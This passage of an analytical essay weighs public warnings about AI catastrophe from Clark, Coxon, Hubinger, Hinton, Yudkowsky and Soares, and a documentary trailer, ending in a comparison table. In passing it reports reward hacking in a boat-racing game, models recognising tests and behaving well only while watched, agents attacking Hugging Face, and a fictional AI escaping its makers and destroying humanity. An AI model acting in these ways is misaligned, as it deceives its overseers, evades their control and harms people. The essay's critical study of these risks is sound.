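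Dev's poster would easily pass this rule, and so would an AI company's advertisement that made people less afraid than they should be. The rule on fear and distress covers only fear that an advertisement causes, though other parts of the code prohibit misleading claims. Under a test of fit, leaving people too calm would also count against a message.

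## How do actual warnings about AI measure up?

Ann and the other advocates are imaginary, so it is easy to say exactly what they believe. With a real warning, people have only the advocate's words, often in somebody else's shortened version. Five questions help in judging it:

1. Does the advocate state an estimate of how likely the catastrophe is?
2. Does the warning evoke about as much fear as that estimate merits?
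3. Does the advocate give evidence?
4. Does the audience keep the probability in view?
5. Does the advocate offer a remedy without overstating it?

The questions assess how somebody warns, so a warning can do badly on all of them even if the danger is real.

### Clark's creatures

In his speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) recalls seeing shapes in his bedroom as a child and fearing that they were creatures who wanted to harm him. When he turned on the light, they were clothes on a chair or a lampshade. He says people today are like that child, except that when they turn on the light they find "true creatures", the AI systems of 2025 and their successors.

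The light showed that the boy's fear was unfitting, but in Clark's new version it confirms the fear. The boy feared both that creatures were there and that they meant him harm. Clark supports the first fear by arguing that AI systems are strange and hard to predict, but the image suggests the second without an argument. The image is also unfair to people who disagree. In Clark's telling they want everyone to "go back to sleep", and anyone who thinks the creature isn't real is guaranteed to lose. Yet someone who thinks AI is an ordinary machine could still want strict tests for it, as people do for aircraft.

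Clark's evidence supports his warning better than his image does. He has watched AI systems improve for a decade as companies gave them more computing power, and he sees no technical obstacle to further progress. Anthropic's newest model at the time, Sonnet 4.5, showed more signs of situational awareness, meaning it sometimes acted as though it knew it was an AI tool. AI systems had also begun to write parts of the software that companies use to train the next ones.

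Clark's most vivid example dates from 2016, when he worked at OpenAI with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. They described an AI system that had learned to play a boat-racing game for points. It never finished the race because it scored more by circling through the same barrel, even though the boat hit walls and caught fire. This is good evidence that a system can pursue the score its makers set instead of what they wanted, but weak evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. Clark says there is no difference between the boat and a language model that tries to be helpful, but a language model has learned a great deal about what people want and can do much more damage than a boat in a game.

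Clark gives no probability of catastrophe. He calls himself "deeply afraid" near the middle of the speech and "a little frightened" at the end. He is optimistic about aligning AI systems, meaning getting them to pursue the aims people intend, but says success isn't certain. He says a self-aware system will "surely eventually" think about how it wants to be designed, but two sentences later says only that he can't rule this out. A listener can't tell whether he puts the chance at 2 percent or 40 percent, and so can't check whether the fear he evokes is in proportion to his estimate.

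In a note he published with the speech, Clark adds that his argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are really self-aware. He is scared because something too complex for anyone to explain or predict is happening inside them. Anxiety fits that kind of uncertainty well. But people who have just heard him say that the clothes on the chair are coming to life may instead fear that a machine is waking up.

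Clark's proposals are modest. He asks other people in AI to spend less time arguing for particular disasters and more time listening, and describes a schoolteacher's nightmare about being stuck in traffic behind a robot car. He also invites the public to make demands of companies like his. People who worry about jobs should force the companies to share economic data, and people who worry about misaligned AI should force them to publish details about it. This remedy seems too small for the fear, since someone convinced that a dangerous creature is in the room will wonder how publishing details would tame it. Clark answers that a crisis will surely come, and that governments will handle it better if companies are already sharing information.

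That month David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, accused Clark of concealing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks in effect charged that the fear was excessive and that Clark had a hidden purpose. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, rejects the second charge. After years of weighing what companies tell journalists, he thinks that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it".

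Albergotti attributes the disagreement over the first charge to Moravec's paradox, the observation that AI can do very hard things and still fail at simple ones. If this continues, AI will need human supervision for most work, and Sacks will be right that the frightening predictions were wrong. Clark thinks it is too early to say, because AI may learn to improve itself.

The speech gives little support to the charge of regulatory capture. Companies that want to keep competitors out usually ask for something like a license, whereas Clark asks for disclosure. But disclosure costs a small company proportionally more than a large one, so the suspicion is not absurd. A suspicious reader will also notice Clark's remark that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things".

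Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety whom Albergotti quotes, accepts that Anthropic's employees are sincere but accuses the company of "tractability washing", or making the problem look manageable. He argues that if the people who warn about AI are still building it, everyone else will assume that building it is all right. On this view, Clark's work on AI makes the danger look easier to fix than it is, even though his statements do not.

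### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate

Jacob Coxon, 27, announced his resignation on X on September 8, 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that the post had more than 115 million views by the next day.

The Free Press Journal's *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade* reports Coxon's central claim that people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Coxon was well placed to know what his colleagues believed. But "could" might mean a one in 100,000 chance or a 50% chance. He also wrote that no other human activity is as dangerous, without giving figures for AI or anything else. One reader could be terrified and another mildly concerned without either misreading him.

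He gave more of his evidence in interviews. He told Mills that AI models now know when people are testing them, and that recent hacking incidents at the leading companies had made the danger evident. He also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but was worried about what the pressure to race would make companies do later. This doesn't contradict his post, because racing may itself be irresponsible. But many people who read that neither company was acting responsibly probably assumed he had seen them compromise on safety.

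Coxon has written that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" in which AI kills everyone, according to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end*. NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet* quotes him as saying that the thought of an alien mind is "pretty terrifying even without any concrete scenario". He has a point, since a chess beginner can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing how. But the beginner knows that the grandmaster wants to win. Listeners who hear no scenario can't check whether what they fear is possible.

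According to Gulf News, a 2025 report by the RAND Corporation, a research organization, concluded that AI could not currently cause the use of nuclear weapons because command systems have safeguards. That could change if governments gave AI a role in launch decisions. RAND also described how an attack with a new pathogen might spread disease in many places at once, but it expected people, not autonomous AI, to carry out the attack.

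Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* reports a similar judgment from Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry. He thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon, but finds Coxon's account of how the companies think plausible and disconcerting. He also says that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields where they expect the disaster to begin.

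Coxon does better on remedies. He is optimistic that American companies can agree to slow down together, and says that the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face has made such agreements more feasible. He doesn't think the world is on track to prevent a global race, and says that preventing one may require something as costly as a temporary ban on making models more capable. He also directly asked researchers at the companies whether they would stay quiet because progress feels inevitable. They are among the few people who can do something about it themselves.

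Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon in a reply on X and added a number (quoted in Stanciuc 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He wrote that he personally thought the chance of AI killing all humans was ">10% within the next decade". He also said that Anthropic was trying its best, but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem.

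Hubinger used no frightening images, and his tone was almost cheerful. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, wonders whether the "maniacally cheery exclamation mark" in the post explains why it provoked such a strong reaction. The estimate itself frightened people, so unless they misunderstood it, their fear was about as strong as the estimate merited.

In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) quotes the estimate correctly but then restates it as a chance of more than 10 percent by 2030. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10 percent risk over ten years is between 4 and 5 percent by the end of 2030, so the restatement more than doubles the estimated risk. The mistake is easy to make because Coxon had written about the end of the decade and Hubinger about the next ten years, and their posts circulated together.

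Shendruk mainly objects that the number sounds scientific and lends authority to a wild claim. Gold (2026), an engineer, agrees in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*. He argues that most people who hear "10%" from Anthropic's head of alignment science will assume it is an expert estimate, and like Narayanan and Kapoor, he denies that anyone has the track record to make one. Harford points to a project that has AI systems forecast disasters, including smaller ones whose forecasts people can later check. The project puts the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050.

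Leaving out the number wouldn't have made Hubinger more honest. AI "could" kill everyone in the sense that an asteroid could, and he used the number to show that he meant something much likelier. He also called it a personal view. The stronger complaint is that he gave almost no reasons for it. His admission that Anthropic has no plan is important evidence, because he is responsible for that work. It shows that a safeguard is missing, but not how probable the catastrophe is without it.

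### Hinton on Newsnight

The day after Coxon resigned, Victoria Derbyshire of the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Geoffrey Hinton whether he thought there was a more than 10 percent chance that AI could kill all humans, potentially within a decade. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he called 10 percent "not an unreasonable estimate" and said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible one. He thought it "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1 percent. Derbyshire checked that she had understood him and said, "Wow... oh my God."

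Hinton's two remarks are hard to reconcile. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is unclear how he can rule out 1 percent. Perhaps he meant only that it would be foolish to rely on 1 percent, but then it would be just as foolish to rely on 90 percent.

Hinton's caveat about uncertainty spread less widely than his estimate. *Newsnight*'s post about the interview, which NDTV Profit's *10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable* (2026) reproduces, opened with Derbyshire's question, Hinton's "Yes" and her astonishment rather than the caveat.

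He named ways AI could do great harm, such as designing viruses, carrying out cyberattacks and causing chaos just by talking to people. These are things a hostile system might do, but he gave less evidence that a system would be hostile. According to Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026), he described two futures, a very good one in which people learn to deal with the dangers in time and a very bad one in which they don't. His remedy was to design AI so that it won't want to get rid of us, but he didn't claim to know how to do that.

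DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, a Chinese report of his October interview with *The Guardian*, says he put the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 percent over the coming decades. He said he used the number to convey that something extremely serious might really happen, not to make a prediction. He compared the risk to a car with a 10 percent chance of rolling over, which nobody would get into. The comparison is a good argument for caution, but it shows how loosely he uses the figure. "The coming decades" leaves the yearly risk unclear, since 10 percent within a decade is about 1 percent a year, and 10 percent within thirty years is about a third of that. Someone who only wants to say that a risk is serious, and that nobody knows how serious, could do so without a percentage.

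Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, objects to Hinton's estimate in Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather'* (2026). He says that a claim doesn't become scientific because a scientist makes it, and questions whether frightening the public serves any useful purpose. The first point is fair, and Hinton himself calls his estimate a "gut feeling" in NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*. The second point is about whether fear is useful, which has no bearing on whether it fits.

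Huang estimates a 0 percent chance that AI will destroy the world by 2030. If that figure is rounded, it is close to what superforecasters would say. But it doesn't refute Hinton, who was talking about the coming decades. A person could consistently believe that the risk is negligible until 2030 and 15 percent by 2050.

### A title with an "if" in it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, state their estimate in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people. In the introduction they limit the claim to systems built with anything like current techniques and understanding, and they insist that they aren't exaggerating.

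The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a claim about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence, not a prediction that everyone will die. Yudkowsky and Soares think the chance that everyone dies in that case is close to 100 percent, but the overall risk also depends on how likely anyone is to build it. A reader who agrees with them, but thinks there is only a 30 percent chance that anyone will build such a system with current methods, should put the overall risk at about 30 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to bring the chance that anyone builds it close to zero.

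The "if" also affects which emotion fits. On Blatter's account, a certain future harm calls for dread rather than fear. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain that everyone would die if anyone built superhuman AI, but whether anyone will build it is still open, so they can fittingly be afraid and ask people to act. A reader who remembers only "everyone dies" may conclude that nothing can be done.

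Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Companies grow AI systems through training and don't design them piece by piece, so nobody can look inside and see what a system is aiming at.
2. Training a system toward one aim gives it drives that match the aim only loosely. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because it provides energy, and people invented sweeteners that provide almost none.
3. A system far more capable than humanity, with aims that don't include human survival, would take the resources people need and defeat any attempt to stop it.
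4. Humanity would not get a second try.

This case is much fuller than those the other warnings offer. It supports serious concern, but less clearly supports near-certainty. A reader who gives each step a 90 percent chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should put the conclusion at about 66 percent, and would need to give each step almost 99 percent to reach 95 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the steps are closely connected, and that many routes lead to the same outcome.

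The second step seems the most doubtful. Engineers, unlike evolution, can test a system and retrain it. The reply is that a capable system might behave well in tests only for as long as it had to. Coxon's remark that models already recognize when people are testing them gives this some support, though a model could recognize a test without plotting against the people who set it.

Part of the book is a story about an AI system called Sable, which escapes from its makers and eventually destroys humanity. Detailed stories can make an outcome seem likelier than it is. Yudkowsky and Soares address this by telling readers that they are predicting the ending, and that the events leading to it are only one way it might happen.

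Their remedy is an international treaty to stop work on superintelligence, with inspectors to monitor the most powerful chips and governments willing to use force if necessary. They don't claim this would be easy or promise that it will happen. They treat it as almost the only remedy, but they explain why, comparing the AI companies' own safety plans to alchemy.

Like Ben, Yudkowsky and Soares seem sincere, and their estimate is far higher than most informed people's. They need to mention that difference when they talk about the book, because the title has no room for it and many more people will hear the title than read the argument.

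### Quotations in a trailer

The 2026 documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became An Apocaloptimist* covers AI's possibilities as well as its potential disasters, according to Abrams. The trailer is more one-sided, at least in the lines Abrams quotes, which appear as subtitles while well-known people in technology speak.

The line about people who don't expect their children to reach high school implies that they put the risk above 50 percent, several times the 10 percent that Hubinger gave as a minimum. For the parents of a four-year-old, that would be the risk within about ten years. Another speaker, asked whether he is confident that things will go right, says "Absolutely not", which somebody who thought there was a 10 percent chance of catastrophe could easily say. A third says that this is the last mistake humanity "will ever get to make". Without the rest of the sentence or the conversation,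 a viewer can't tell which mistake he means or how likely he thinks it is.

The three lines therefore imply very different estimates, and only the first implies a number. Placed one after another, they sound like a single opinion that experts share. Each speaker may have been honest and explained in a long interview how likely he thought the catastrophe was, but the person who chose the lines is responsible for the impression they make together. Trailers are made to sell tickets, so an editor may have done what Eli does and picked the most gripping lines without asking how afraid people should be.

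Viewers who see the film can correct the impression, but many people see only the trailer. An editor could help them by adding one line from a speaker who expects things to go well, or a figure with a date. Either addition would take a few seconds and need not make the trailer dull.

### Does doom sell AI?

Skeptics say AI companies talk about extinction because it makes their products seem powerful. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, writes that if AI can wipe out civilization, "it can surely handle some work emails". Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public when Coxon resigned, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). NDTV reports that the investor Michael Burry suggests their leaders want to push up valuations or hide a slowdown in progress. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on an OpenAI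 advisory council, told Gulf News that the scenarios are science fiction that helps the companies recruit.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, thinks AI companies fight regulation by drawing attention to future harms and away from present ones, such as discrimination and deepfakes, whereas tobacco companies fought it by casting doubt on the evidence that smoking was harmful. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them kept to it. That September the president of the European Commission repeated their language about extinction, and then praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States.

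The sequence is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the executives planned it. Kayser-Bril thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked and kept telling it. Their failure to stop developing AI also doesn't settle whether they believe their warnings. Coxon says that people at Anthropic understand the risks and keep going because they expect someone less careful to get there first. A company could therefore believe in the danger, call for everyone to stop and still refuse to stop alone.

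A simple calculation shows how much a commercial motive should count. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI is extremely dangerous, and then hears an AI company say that it is. If the company would say so 80 percent of the time when the danger was real, and 20 percent of the time when it wasn't, her estimate should rise to about 31 percent:

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31

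If the company profits from alarm and would issue the warning 80 percent of the time whether or not the danger was real, the warning is not evidence either way, and her estimate should stay at 10 percent. She would have reason to lower it only if companies were more likely to warn when the danger wasn't real.

So the motive is a good reason to give the company's word less weight and to look for evidence that doesn't depend on it, such as what happened at Hugging Face, or arguments that anyone can check. But whether fear of AI fits depends on how dangerous AI is, and the share price has no effect on that. Someone who concludes that there is nothing to fear because a seller benefits from the fear is treating a reason to doubt the seller as evidence that the seller is wrong.

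The motive for warnings is also more mixed than skeptics assume, since warnings can sell a product but also invite laws against it. After Coxon's post, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Fortune. Kayser-Bril notes that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe, presumably because it thought admitting the danger would be bad for business. But warnings don't seem to have kept investors away from Anthropic. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, jokes that its new shareholders can't say Amodei didn't warn them.

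Coxon's finances show how hard it is to judge someone's motives. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, so he gave up money to speak. But he kept his shares in OpenAI. In NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, the political scientist Rob Reich asks him why. He answers that he likes money and agrees that it's "blood money", which hardly sounds like a sales pitch. He also says that he isn't sure he was right to leave. If talk of doom raises valuations, he gains from his own warning, and if it leads to a ban, he loses. Neither possibility is much evidence of whether he believes the warning.

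The same caution applies to people who reassure. Hinton points out that Huang has a large financial interest in not slowing AI down, because he wants to sell more chips. Hinton is right that this is a reason to check Huang's claims, but it doesn't show that Huang is wrong, any more than Anthropic's interests show that Hubinger is.

Philip Ball, writing in Prospect, makes the more searching criticism that journalists have hardly asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims come from, assuming that the people who make a technology must know best. The linguist Emily Bender has also objected to how "expertise is being constructed" in coverage of AI. Reporters believe insiders, whether they promise wonders or predict doom, and ignore critics or put them in a box for skeptics. Ball suspects that the industry has talked about its own dangerous genius for so long that it now believes in it, which would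 make its leaders sincere but careless.

Bender and Ball are right that knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone an expert on epidemics, nuclear command or politics, all of which matter to whether a catastrophe would happen. This is why the RAND report is useful. But outside experts could raise an estimate of the risk as well as lower it, so the objection is a reason to ask more people, not to assume the insiders are wrong.

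Ball also argues that AI researchers have a crude idea of the human mind, and that hardly any cognitive scientists share Hinton's suspicion that today's AI is conscious. This counts against Clark's image of a creature coming to life, but much less against the danger, since a virus can kill without being conscious or humanlike. Ball accepts that malicious people could wreak havoc with AI. He and Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, worry that rules written for a "future fantasy" would leave the companies' present power untouched. That is a good reason for legislators not to think only about extinction, but it doesn't settle how afraid of extinction anyone should be.

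The table applies the five questions to each warning. Coxon, Hubinger and Hinton have separate rows because they made different claims, even though many people heard their warnings as one story.

| Warning | Estimate stated? | Fear in proportion to it? | Evidence given? | Probability kept in view? | Remedy offered without overstatement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark's speech | No | Impossible to check, though the imagery is stronger than his optimism suggests | Yes, but more for unpredictability than for catastrophe | No | Yes, though disclosure seems small for the danger |
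| Coxon's resignation | No, only "could" | Impossible to check | Some, mostly in later interviews | No | Yes, and he says it may be costly |
| Hubinger's reply | Yes, over 10% within a decade | Yes | Little, apart from the lack of a plan | Yes, though others changed the date | No remedy, and he admits there is no plan |
| Hinton on *Newsnight* | Yes, about 10%, with a caveat | Yes | Some, mostly about what a hostile AI could do | Yes, but *Newsnight*'s post led without the caveat | A goal, without a claim to know how to reach it |
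| Yudkowsky and Soares's book | Near-certainty, if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods | Yes, but stronger than most informed estimates support | Yes, the fullest of the warnings, though not enough for near-certainty | Partly, because readers must supply the chance that anyone builds it | Yes, a treaty that they admit is hard |
| Quotations in the trailer for *The AI Doc* | No, and the lines imply very different ones | No, because viewers have no estimate to go by | No | No | No |
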